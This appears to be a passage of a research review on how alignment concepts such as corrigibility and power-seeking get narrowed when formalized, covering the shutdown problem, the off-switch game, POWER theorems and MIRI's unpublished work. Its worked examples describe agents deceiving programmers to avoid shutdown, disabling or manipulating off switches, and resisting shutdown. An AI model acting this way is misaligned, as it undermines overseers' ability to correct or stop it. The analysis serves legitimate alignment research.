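Scientists also have career reasons to stay with what they know. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often biomedical chemists do this, using 6.5 million article abstracts. They counted two chemicals as linked when the same article covered both, and checked whether earlier articles had linked them. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links in published articles repeated known ones. Another 12.4 percent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 percent involved a chemical new to the literature.

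These shares barely changed even though the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Most possible links are surely not worth studying, but Foster and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain why the shares stayed so stable.

New work earned more citations when it succeeded. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average in their first three years, compared with 11.00 for articles with a new link and 12.90 for articles with a new chemical. A scientist who cares only about expected citations should multiply these figures by each project's chance of reaching publication. She should be indifferent between a new link and a familiar one when

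$$p_{\text{new}} \times 11.00 = p_{\text{repeat}} \times 8.38,$$

which makes $p_{\text{new}}$ about 76 percent of $p_{\text{repeat}}$. For a new chemical the figure is 65 percent. If familiar projects reach publication 80 percent of the time, a project on a new link has to succeed at least 61 percent of the time to be worth choosing, and one on a new chemical 52 percent.

Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, and conclude that the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk. They suggest that scientists who take the risk anyway are hoping for exceptional recognition, and winners of 137 scientific prizes did publish more new chemicals than their colleagues. But the data contain no failed projects, so the success rates are guesses. The 85.8 percent figure also leaves out failed attempts. If a new link were half as likely as a familiar one to reach publication,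 new links would make up about a quarter of all attempts rather than a seventh. The publication counts can't test Wentworth's selection model either, because it says that researchers without visible progress leave, and the counts don't follow people who left.

Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, articles on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than articles on popular ones. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that neglected genes are a safe choice for a young biologist, because it leaves out projects that never led to an article.

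### Ideas that waited for a model

The economist Paul Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* (1994) describes a case where the obstacle was mathematics. In the 1940s and 1950s, development economists argued that a poor country could stay poor because modernization is profitable only when enough of it happens at once. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 workers from the land into one new shoe factory. On its own, the factory would probably lose money because its workers could not buy all those shoes, but it might succeed if many other industries expanded at the same time. This idea became known as the Big Push.

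The argument depends on economies of scale, since otherwise someone could build a smaller factory. But economies of scale usually lead to a few large firms with power over prices, and economists at the time could model a whole economy only if no firm had that power. As economists came to expect formal models, they neglected the argument. By the 1970s, when Krugman was a student, it seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless". Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labour, which left out economies of scale, inspired a huge literature because theorists could model it, even though Krugman considers the evidence for it weak and the neglected argument more interesting.

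In 1989 Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny published a formal model of the Big Push. In Krugman's simplified version, each good has an equal share of the labour force, $\ell$ workers. With traditional methods each worker makes one unit, which sells for 1. A modern factory needs $F + cQ$ workers to make $Q$ units, where $F$ is a fixed requirement and $c$ is less than 1, and it must pay $w$ times the traditional wage. It can't charge more than 1, because traditional producers would undercut it. A factory that modernizes alone sells $\ell$ units, while if all industries modernize, each sells $(\ell - F)/c$. The two conditions for making a profit are

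$$\ell > w(F + c\,\ell) \quad \text{(alone)}, \qquad \frac{\ell - F}{c} > w\,\ell \quad \text{(together)}.$$

Suppose $\ell$ is 100, $F$ is 40, $c$ is 0.4 and $w$ is 1.4. A factory that modernizes alone needs 80 workers, so it pays 112 in wages and takes in 100. If every industry modernizes, each makes 150 units with 100 workers and pays 140 in wages, so all of them profit. The country can therefore stay poor or prosper with the same technology. With these values of $\ell$, $F$ and $c$, both outcomes are possible only when modern wages are between 25 and 50 percent above traditional ones. Factories modernize without any push if the gap is smaller and never modernize if it is larger.

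Krugman uses this example to defend formal modelling. The verbal argument made the Big Push sound inevitable, while the model identifies the conditions under which it happens and gives economists something to measure. The model also settled a confusion. Many economists had thought the idea was nonsense, and many others had thought it needed a complicated mixture of cultural and psychological causes. Krugman argues that nobody can avoid simplified models, since people who reject them rely on metaphors, which are models too. He also thinks ideas without a model rarely last, because other people can't reproduce or teach them.

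Krugman admits that this has a drawback, and compares it to the history of European maps of Africa. Early maps, based on travellers' reports, showed real cities and rivers in the interior, but also people with mouths in their stomachs. As mapmakers raised their standards, they removed the real cities and rivers along with the monsters, and the interior was blank for a long time. He thinks such a temporary loss may be inevitable.

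Krugman's account is one modeller's reading of one episode, and he chose an idea that eventually came back. A history like this would leave out ideas that nobody ever modelled. Krugman advises modellers to look for neglected insights among people who don't write models, then remarks that, strangely, he can't think of any. There may be none, but someone with the blind spot he describes would also have trouble thinking of examples.

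### From genes to alignment concepts

The numbers from biology can't be applied to alignment. Stoeger and colleagues could compare how much each gene is studied with how important it is because they had a list of genes and some imperfect measures of what each one does. Nobody has a complete list of alignment concepts, and researchers can split or merge them. Researchers also disagree about which concepts matter, so nobody can calculate how closely effort follows importance.

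The effect of shared tools transfers more easily to alignment. Biologists are more likely to highlight a gene if a laboratory can order the materials to study it, and the causal models behind several existing definitions of alignment concepts may influence researchers' choices in the same way. If so, the next concepts to get exact definitions will tend to be those that fit causal models, whether or not they matter most, which is a prediction researchers can check. Stoeger and colleagues suspect that their findings extend to other fields, and mention that mathematicians studied smooth curves almost exclusively for centuries before turning to infinitely rough ones.

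The gem experiment applies only partly to alignment theory. A definition of a simplified concept resembles the ruby, since it has some value and others can build on it at once, while a theorist who spends years on the full concept puts in the effort for a result that everyone could use. Alignment theory also has few researchers, and in the genetic data the loss was greatest where few scientists worked. But the players knew what a ruby was worth and how likely they were to find a diamond, whereas theorists don't know how valuable a simplified definition would be or how likely they are to define the full concept.

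Krugman's case is the closest match because it concerns ideas and formal methods. Economists had no full model of the Big Push for over 40 years because they lacked the mathematics for it, even though its central idea made sense. The same could be true of a concept like scheming or gradual disempowerment, so the lack of a definition is only weak evidence that the concept is confused. But Krugman also says that the early writers were often vague about what their arguments depended on, and without a model, even specialists had trouble telling a sound idea in vague language from a muddled one.

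## How a hard concept is replaced by a version that can be formalized

Economists set the Big Push aside for decades because they could not model it. A theorist who cannot model a concept can instead define something close to it and study that. She lists what people mean by the informal word, keeps the items that some existing formalism can express, proves theorems about those items, and publishes the theorems under the old word. The first three steps are ordinary good practice. Reusing the old word causes most of the trouble, because later readers see a familiar name and may not know what she left out.

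### Explication and changing the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended a careful version of this procedure, which he called explication. In explication, a theorist replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains that the theorist first uses examples to settle which uses of the old concept matter. The new concept should then be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful (useful for stating laws or proving theorems) and simple. Each of these is a matter of degree, and the theorist can give up some similarity to meet the other aims. For example, people had always counted whales as fish, but biologists stopped doing so because the new classification served biology better.

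Carnap allowed several exact concepts to share one informal word, which once led him to confuse two of them. When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they may mean that it makes the hypothesis probable, or more probable than before. Suppose "probable" means above 80 percent, and a result lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 95 to 90 percent. The result confirms the hypothesis in the first sense but counts against it in the second. Carnap later acknowledged that parts of his 1950 book on probability had not kept the two senses apart, though he had defined each exactly.

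P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that offering exact scientific concepts to someone with a philosophical problem "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise because ordinary language is vague, so a problem that disappears in a more exact language was never a real one.

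*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) argues that Strawson's objection is subtler than this exchange suggests. Strawson thought that solving a philosophical problem means finding where a puzzling line of reasoning goes wrong and explaining why it had seemed right. Scientific concepts have narrower purposes than everyday ones, so the puzzle may never arise when we use them. For example, if an object feels warm to one person and cold to another, we may wonder whether it is really either. Physicists can replace "warmer" with temperature and state the gas laws, but we can't learn from a thermometer reading what was wrong with our question.

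Carnap's reply has little force in alignment. Whether a powerful AI system will let people correct it is a practical question, and defining "correct" in a way that makes the question easy does not settle it. Pinder, following Jonah Schupbach, distinguishes theorists who give priority to keeping a new concept similar to the old one from those who give priority to making it fruitful. Alignment theorists usually need to put similarity first, at least for the parts of the concept that concern danger. For example, a definition of corrigibility that lets an agent lie to its operators does not serve the concept's purpose, even if it produces excellent theorems.

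### Why theorists accept a poor fit

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher trained in theoretical computer science, gave one explanation in 2021. He described "obsessive formalization", the urge to turn a muddy discussion into a mathematical definition as soon as possible and then study the definition instead of the idea. Mathematics felt more like real work to him than talking did, and he thought the relief of being formal again made it easy to skip checking whether the definition fit the idea.

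Shimi admitted that he had done this himself. He had proposed a formal account of goal-directedness, and John Wentworth pointed out that it was ad hoc. He had also written a post arguing that he could clarify goal-directedness without looking closely at what people needed the concept for, but later decided this was wrong. His diagnosis comes mostly from introspection. He expected it to mislead philosophers and social scientists, whom he encouraged to build more formal models.

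The criticism led Wentworth to write *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, in which he imagines early twentieth-century engineers who need to measure how much information one variable carries about another. The statistician Karl Pearson offers the square of his correlation coefficient, which is easy to calculate, is zero when there is no information, and is one only when either variable fully determines the other. The engineers then design a military code in which the visible signal has zero correlation with the secret message, but the enemy can still read their messages.

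For example, suppose the secret $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the visible signal is $Y = X^2$. The correlation between them is zero, because $X = 1$ and $X = −1$ are equally likely and both give $Y = 1$. But anyone who sees $Y$ knows whether the secret is zero. Claude Shannon's measure, mutual information, is the number of bits saved on average in sending $X$ if the receiver already knows $Y$. Here it is about 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits, so more than half the secret has leaked.

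The engineers accepted Pearson's measure because it had several of the properties people wanted. Wentworth calls it a proxy, meaning that it tracks the real concept in ordinary cases but not under adversarial pressure, which in his story comes from the enemy. Definitions of safety concepts carry a similar risk, since a capable agent that optimizes for meeting a definition will tend to find the cases where the definition does not match the concept.

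Theorists may also choose a formalism because their audience already uses it. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, argues that alignment researchers wasted effort, and sometimes confused themselves, by recasting their ideas to suit machine-learning researchers. (An ontology is the set of basic concepts a community uses to describe its subject.) Machine-learning researchers expected an agent's goals to be specified through a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a score, and even the idea of instructing an AI system in plain English did not fit that expectation.

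Ngo's main example is "goal misgeneralization", a term for when a system behaves well in training but pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The term implies that the system missed a correct way to generalize from the training data. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that correct generalization isn't well defined. He also doubts the value of a MIRI paper that formalized convergent instrumental goals (goals that are useful for almost any aim, such as acquiring resources), though he thinks it confused fewer people. He himself wrote a long paper largely to make alignment concepts understandable in machine-learning terms, and he now values it much less.

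These are one researcher's judgments, and Ngo himself gives a possible counterexample. Owain Evans recast one idea as "out-of-context reasoning", which seems to have helped him and others run interesting experiments. Ngo also credits machine-learning researchers with pushing alignment researchers to be more precise. He doesn't think the informal concepts are fine as they are, since he considers several current ones, including scheming, too vague or confused to support clear thinking.

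### Corrigibility becomes a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, began with a broad idea and asked at least four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least reports the damage.
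- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

Ideally, they wanted a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, but they wrote that nobody was close to formalizing such an agent.

They then turned to an example they called the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. This function must make the agent shut down when the programmers press the button, but give it no reason to prevent them from pressing it or to make them press it. It must also lead the agent to build successors only if they obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

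This version leaves out attempts to alter the agent and the demand to repair safety measures. Manipulation matters only if it affects the button. The problem is still hard. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after a press is worth $c$, and the programmers will press the button with probability ½. If the agent leaves them alone, it expects $5 + c/2$. If it can deceive them so that they never press, at a loss of 1, it gets 9, which is better whenever $c$ is below 8. If it can make them press for certain, it gets $c$, which is better whenever $c$ is above 10. Values of $c$ between 8 and 10 remove both incentives in this example, but as the loss from deception shrinks, $c$ has to be closer to 10.

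Soares and colleagues tried to keep the two outcomes balanced automatically, using a version of a technique by Stuart Armstrong, one of their co-authors. If $U_N$ is the normal utility function and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down, the agent gets $U_N$ when nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ when somebody does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

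for the agent's first action $a$. The correction $f$ makes the agent expect the same utility in both cases, so it won't pay anything to change the probability of a press.

They found that this agent still misbehaves. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the toss is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and $f$ gives the agent the same amount when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. It also won't give up any utility, however little, to make the systems it builds obey shutdown commands.

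Soares and colleagues said in the abstract that they had no solution that met all five requirements. They also said they were using a toy model to learn about corrigibility and did not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents.

### The off-switch game

A year later, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different model, in which an agent could have a positive reason to keep its off switch. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

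Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human always knows which case she is in and chooses correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

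Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case. Deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e,$$

which equals the value of acting at once when $e$ is 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better to bypass her. The threshold matches the robot's own 40 percent chance of being wrong, and this is no coincidence. With these payoffs, if the robot is confident enough to prefer acting to switching itself off, it defers only as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 percent sure its plan is good stops deferring once her error rate passes 5 percent.

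Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this effect themselves. In their example, an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also note that the robot in the game can learn only from the human's choice. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Later work found further limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite risk, that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so readily that it is of little use. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI system each see only part of the situation. The system can then have reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational, because she may block a good plan if she lacks a fact that the system has.

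The game leaves out most of what Soares and colleagues had asked for. The robot can't mislead the human about its plan, the off switch can't break, and the game ends before the robot could build a successor. The game also relies on making the agent uncertain about its goal, an approach that Soares and colleagues had already considered and rejected as a route to corrigibility in general. Their example was an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game assumes that the robot's theory of what counts as good for the human is correct, so it leaves out the case where that theory is wrong, which is when programmers most need to correct the agent.

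### How the name moved to the narrower version

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their game a modest title, but they described the earlier paper as using "corrigible" for agents that let people switch them off, which is only part of one item on the original list.

Other researchers took the button requirements as the definition of corrigibility. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presents the button model's five requirements, paraphrased from Soares and colleagues, as "Corrigibility". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) credits Soares and colleagues with introducing the word "corrigible" and then lists the same five. The original paper provides some basis for this, since it says a corrigible utility function must meet "at least" these requirements to solve the shutdown problem. But readers would not learn from the later papers that corrigibility once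 included repairing broken safeguards.

The meaning of "the shutdown problem" has also shifted, and in eleven years it and "corrigibility" have partly swapped meanings. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) says that Soares and colleagues originally framed the shutdown problem broadly, and he gives their four general demands as its content. In their 2015 paper, those demands describe corrigibility, and the shutdown problem is the small example that follows. Thorstad does state that deception, repair and the preservation of safety measures lie outside his discussion.

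### Whether recent work restores what was dropped

Recent research has made the most progress on successor systems, for which Soares and colleagues had no comparable results in 2015. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method for converting an existing goal into one that accepts updates. It claims that the method meets the other four button requirements, with an extension for newly created agents. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that an agent violates the safety requirements over many steps, and the proof covers agents that create copies of themselves.

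Manipulation has come back in a narrower form, as a rule against lying. Nayebi's agent has five scores, weighted so that the more important ones always outweigh the less important ones. Deferring to the human ranks first, then keeping the off switch usable, then truthfulness, and the agent's ordinary task ranks last. The agent gets +1 for truthfulness if every sentence it utters is true of the situation and of what it has observed, and −1 otherwise. This rules out lying, but an agent still gets +1 if it misleads by choosing which true things to say, or if it says nothing about a danger it has noticed.

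Soares and colleagues had warned about this type of solution. If an agent has a reason to mislead its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Nayebi answers that deference outranks the task, so the agent has no reason to mislead them as long as designers specify or learn the scores accurately. On this view, the remaining difficulty is ordinary machine learning, particularly gathering enough varied data. But the agent defers because it gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. The theorem shows that lower-ranked scores can't override that reward in the model, but it doesn't show how to produce an agent that values waiting in situations its designers never thought of.

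Repair is still missing, and Nayebi's score for the off switch may even discourage it. In the one-round version, let $u$ be 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$-\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[u]\,\right|,$$

so the agent loses points for any change in the expected chance that the switch works. Disabling a working switch changes this chance from 1 to 0 and costs one point. Repairing a broken switch changes it from 0 to 1 and also costs one point. The one-round game contains no option to repair anything, so this does not affect the theorem. But someone who kept the original list in view would probably have noticed that the formula treats repair and sabotage alike.

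*Corrigibility Transformation* leaves part of the problem to the goal being converted. Other researchers had proposed that a corrigible agent should also keep people well enough informed to request shutdown when it would help, and should make sure that shutting down does no harm. The transformation doesn't add these properties, which the paper says the original goal can supply. This approach is sensible, but designers would then need a goal that already includes much of what they hoped corrigibility would save them from specifying.

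### Power-seeking becomes an average

Researchers also worry that advanced AI systems will seek power. Informally, this covers gaining resources and influence over people, and avoiding shutdown. The usual argument is that these help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all pursue them. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

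They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). An agent moves between states, its actions determine or influence where it goes next, and each state gives a reward. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$. Turner and colleagues don't fix one reward function but average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of them:

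$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The definition of POWER subtracts the reward of the current state because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. A state has high POWER if an agent there could do well on average across many possible goals.

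Suppose an agent can go either to end state A, where it stays forever, or to a hub from which it can reach end state B or C. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and $\gamma$ is close to 1, so that only the final state matters. From A the agent gets A's reward, which averages 1/2. From the hub it picks the better of B and C, whose reward averages 2/3. The hub therefore has more POWER.

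The hub is also optimal for most goals, because A is the better choice only when it has the highest reward of the three end states. Each is equally likely to be highest, so the hub is optimal with probability 2/3. If it led to nine end states instead of two, the probability would be 9/10. If A stands for being switched off, then staying on is optimal for most randomly chosen goals, although none of them includes a wish to survive.

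Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind for environments with a certain symmetry, roughly that one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and more. In these environments, swapping the rewards of some states turns any reward function that favors the choice with fewer options into one that favors the choice with more. The theorems concern optimal policies, the best possible behavior for a given reward function, in finite and fully specified environments.

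The result depends on these assumptions more than the word "tend" suggests. If designers reliably gave A a reward of 1, the hub would never be strictly better, although its POWER under the original distribution would still be 2/3. The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If she replaces A with three distinguishable end states that the agent can choose among, that side has POWER 3/4, more than the hub's 2/3, and is optimal with probability 3/5. The definition also leaves out influence over other people, which is much of what worries those who fear power-seeking AI.

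Many readers took the theorems as evidence about the AI systems that companies would train. Thorstad lists them among the formal results used to argue that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. Turner came to object to such readings, and wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies help forecast what reinforcement learning produces. Training doesn't draw a goal at random from a distribution, and a trained system need not behave optimally for any simple reward function. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results beyond optimal policies to a wide class of decision procedures whose targets depend on adjustable parameters. This removed the assumption of optimality but left open which parameters real training would select.

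In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how much of the informal argument survives. He asks which choices rationality would favor for an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward choices that offer more choices later. The last resembles the hub. He finds no bias toward the other supposedly universal means, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe.

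In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney builds his own formal account and is somewhat more favorable to the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thinks the claim contains some truth but may predict little, because nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

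Thorstad's objection doesn't depend on POWER. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, can conflict with avoiding shutdown. An existential catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. Showing that agents would resist shutdown in the situations that matter most requires assumptions about which goals they have and how they weigh them, and an average over arbitrary goals can't provide those.

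### When a narrow version is an honest first step

A theorist could defend the button, the off-switch game and POWER as the kind of special cases that usually come before a general theory. Nothing can be proved about a list of vague demands, and a small model may reveal a difficulty that nobody saw in the informal version. This defense is often right. Before the coin example, few people would have guessed that an agent carefully balanced between two outcomes might build a machine to press its own button.

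Whether a result about the formalized version applies to the full concept depends partly on whether the result is positive or negative. Soares and colleagues included the shutdown requirements in what they meant by corrigibility, so a design that fails those requirements is not corrigible in their sense. Their negative results therefore apply to corrigibility, at least for agents that maximize expected utility in the way they modeled. A positive result, such as a robot in a game deferring to a well-informed human, doesn't establish corrigibility, because the robot might fail requirements that the game leaves out.

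The narrow version also has to keep whatever made the original hard. The button model does this fairly well, since the agent still has incentives to resist correction and the theorist has to remove them. The off-switch game keeps less of the difficulty, because it assumes the robot already has the right goal and is uncertain only about the details.

A narrow model can help by showing which assumption produces a problem. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button and doesn't mind the tampering itself. Thorstad points out that some natural responses deny this assumption. Designers could try to build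 an agent that does mind tampering, an option they might not have singled out without the theorem.

Soares and colleagues met the most basic condition by printing the full list of demands before the small model, so readers could compare the two. Pinder's account of explication allows a theorist to introduce an exact concept without giving up the old one, which Pinder calls partial explication. For example, a physicist who uses temperature at work may still ask at dinner whether the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. Similarly, someone who proves a theorem about off switches can keep using "corrigible" for the broader idea. This becomes much harder once a later paper gives the narrow version as its definition of the word.

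## Failed and abandoned attempts that leave no record

A theorist who can't define a concept, or even a narrower version of it, usually has nothing to publish. Her notes contain half-finished definitions and a list of counterexamples to each. If she moves on without writing them up, nobody outside her group learns that she tried, and someone else may later spend months on the same definitions.

This third filter hides the total number of attempts, which outsiders would need to calculate a success rate. Suppose they can find 12 successful attempts to formalize alignment concepts and 3 failed ones, an apparent success rate of 80 percent. Even if theorists publish every success, the true rate depends on what share of their failures they publish. If they publish one failure in ten, there were 30 failures, and the true rate is 12 out of 42, or about 29 percent. If they publish half, there were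 6 failures, and the true rate is 12 out of 18, or about 67 percent.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered most of the work on research directions that MIRI had started in 2017 alongside agent foundations. Soares described these directions only in outline. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimization that would be easier to align than current machine learning, and its researchers tested their intuitions by building software.

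One of his reasons was that MIRI was in a hurry, and he thought outsiders would gain little from half-confused ideas that took a long time to explain. He also worried that an insight about alignment might help people build more capable AI systems, and such effects are hard to predict. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be unsafe to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Hiding failures was not among his reasons.

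Soares expected substantial costs, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty for donors in judging whether the work deserved support.

The policy can also hide successes. In the same post, Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its important properties. He said a paper would be out soon, then corrected this to "eventually". Readers had no proof to check, so they could not sensibly count the result. Outsiders therefore can't assume that everything MIRI kept private had failed.

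### What MIRI later reported

In 2018 nobody working on the new directions expected to abandon them soon. In December 2019 MIRI still thought it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

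This admission is unusually frank, but it is weak evidence of whether any particular concept was clear. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. A flawed theory might mean that some of the concepts were confused, but poor execution would not. Outsiders who had never seen the work couldn't tell which explanation was right, and some MIRI staff still hoped to rescue the work. The project also wasn't purely an attempt at formalization. Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, calls the 2017 directions "engineering-heavy" in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

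MIRI's public output in 2020 included two new mathematical frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames model agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. Someone who followed only MIRI's publications would have seen a good year for formalization, even though its largest research effort failed that year. MIRI warned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

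Even less is public about what came next. When a reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser asked which projects had failed, an employee, speaking personally, replied that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee described it as an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea, and still thought it had been the right bet. The employee didn't say what the idea was, or whether the push was part of the directions Soares had already written off.

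In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI then announced that public communication and policy had replaced technical research as its top priority, because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024, explaining that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results soon enough. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

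All these explanations are about speed. Bourgon reports that in a poll from late 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence within nine years. Someone with that expectation should drop a theory programme that needs thirty years, even if it is going well. The closure is therefore evidence that agent foundations was progressing more slowly than MIRI thought necessary, but weak evidence that its concepts could not be defined. MIRI had considered keeping the group under its financial sponsorship, and it praised the team's work when it let them go. A commenter on the announcement said a postmortem on agent foundations would be really interesting to read.

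Abram Demski, a member of the team, writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression is that this slows it down significantly. In 2018, Soares had predicted the opposite, a significant net speed-up. Neither had a comparison group. Demski planned to continue with tiling agents, and he still considered confusion about concepts such as human values to be the bottleneck in AI safety.

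### Progress scores

MIRI once published something close to a record of where it was failing. In its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant took over forecasting progress in each area of its alignment research. The post also gave the scores for earlier years, on a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable").

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
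| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting agents smarter than oneself) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Error tolerance (including corrigibility) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification (giving a system the right goals) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first area, which produced logical induction, averages 4, while error tolerance and value specification each average about 1.3. MIRI had predicted a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016 but got a 1 each time. A reader who saw only the published papers would have had trouble working this out.

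The same post also shows how easily such a record can disappear. When MIRI reorganized its categories, it merged most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into a new one called "robust delegation". The new category scores 3, 4 and 4, the same as Vingean reflection, because MIRI rated each area mainly by its most important result of the year. The weak results in error tolerance and value specification therefore no longer show in the scores. Readers can notice this because MIRI printed both versions and warned that the new categories made its forecasts look better than they were.

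The scores are limited evidence because MIRI's researchers were grading MIRI's work and left out research they didn't expect to make public soon. A low score also doesn't show whether many people tried to define a concept or whether it got little attention that year.

### Surveys of what people are working on

Surveys of the field may not be enough to reconstruct the missing attempts. Gavin, an alignment researcher, helped compile a long index of active research agendas in 2023. He complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", or of which projects were old ones under new names. The active agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field, so researchers must have dropped, finished or renamed a great deal of work.

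The index can't show how many projects failed or were abandoned, because it included an agenda only if the compilers had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. The compilers also left out secret work. These criteria make sense for a newcomer who wants to know whom to join.

Comparing one year's list of research agendas with the next doesn't reliably show which ones were abandoned. A researcher listed in the 2023 index happened to notice that he was missing from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and commented that he was still working on the same agenda. The compilers then added it back. Someone who had given up would have had less reason to comment.

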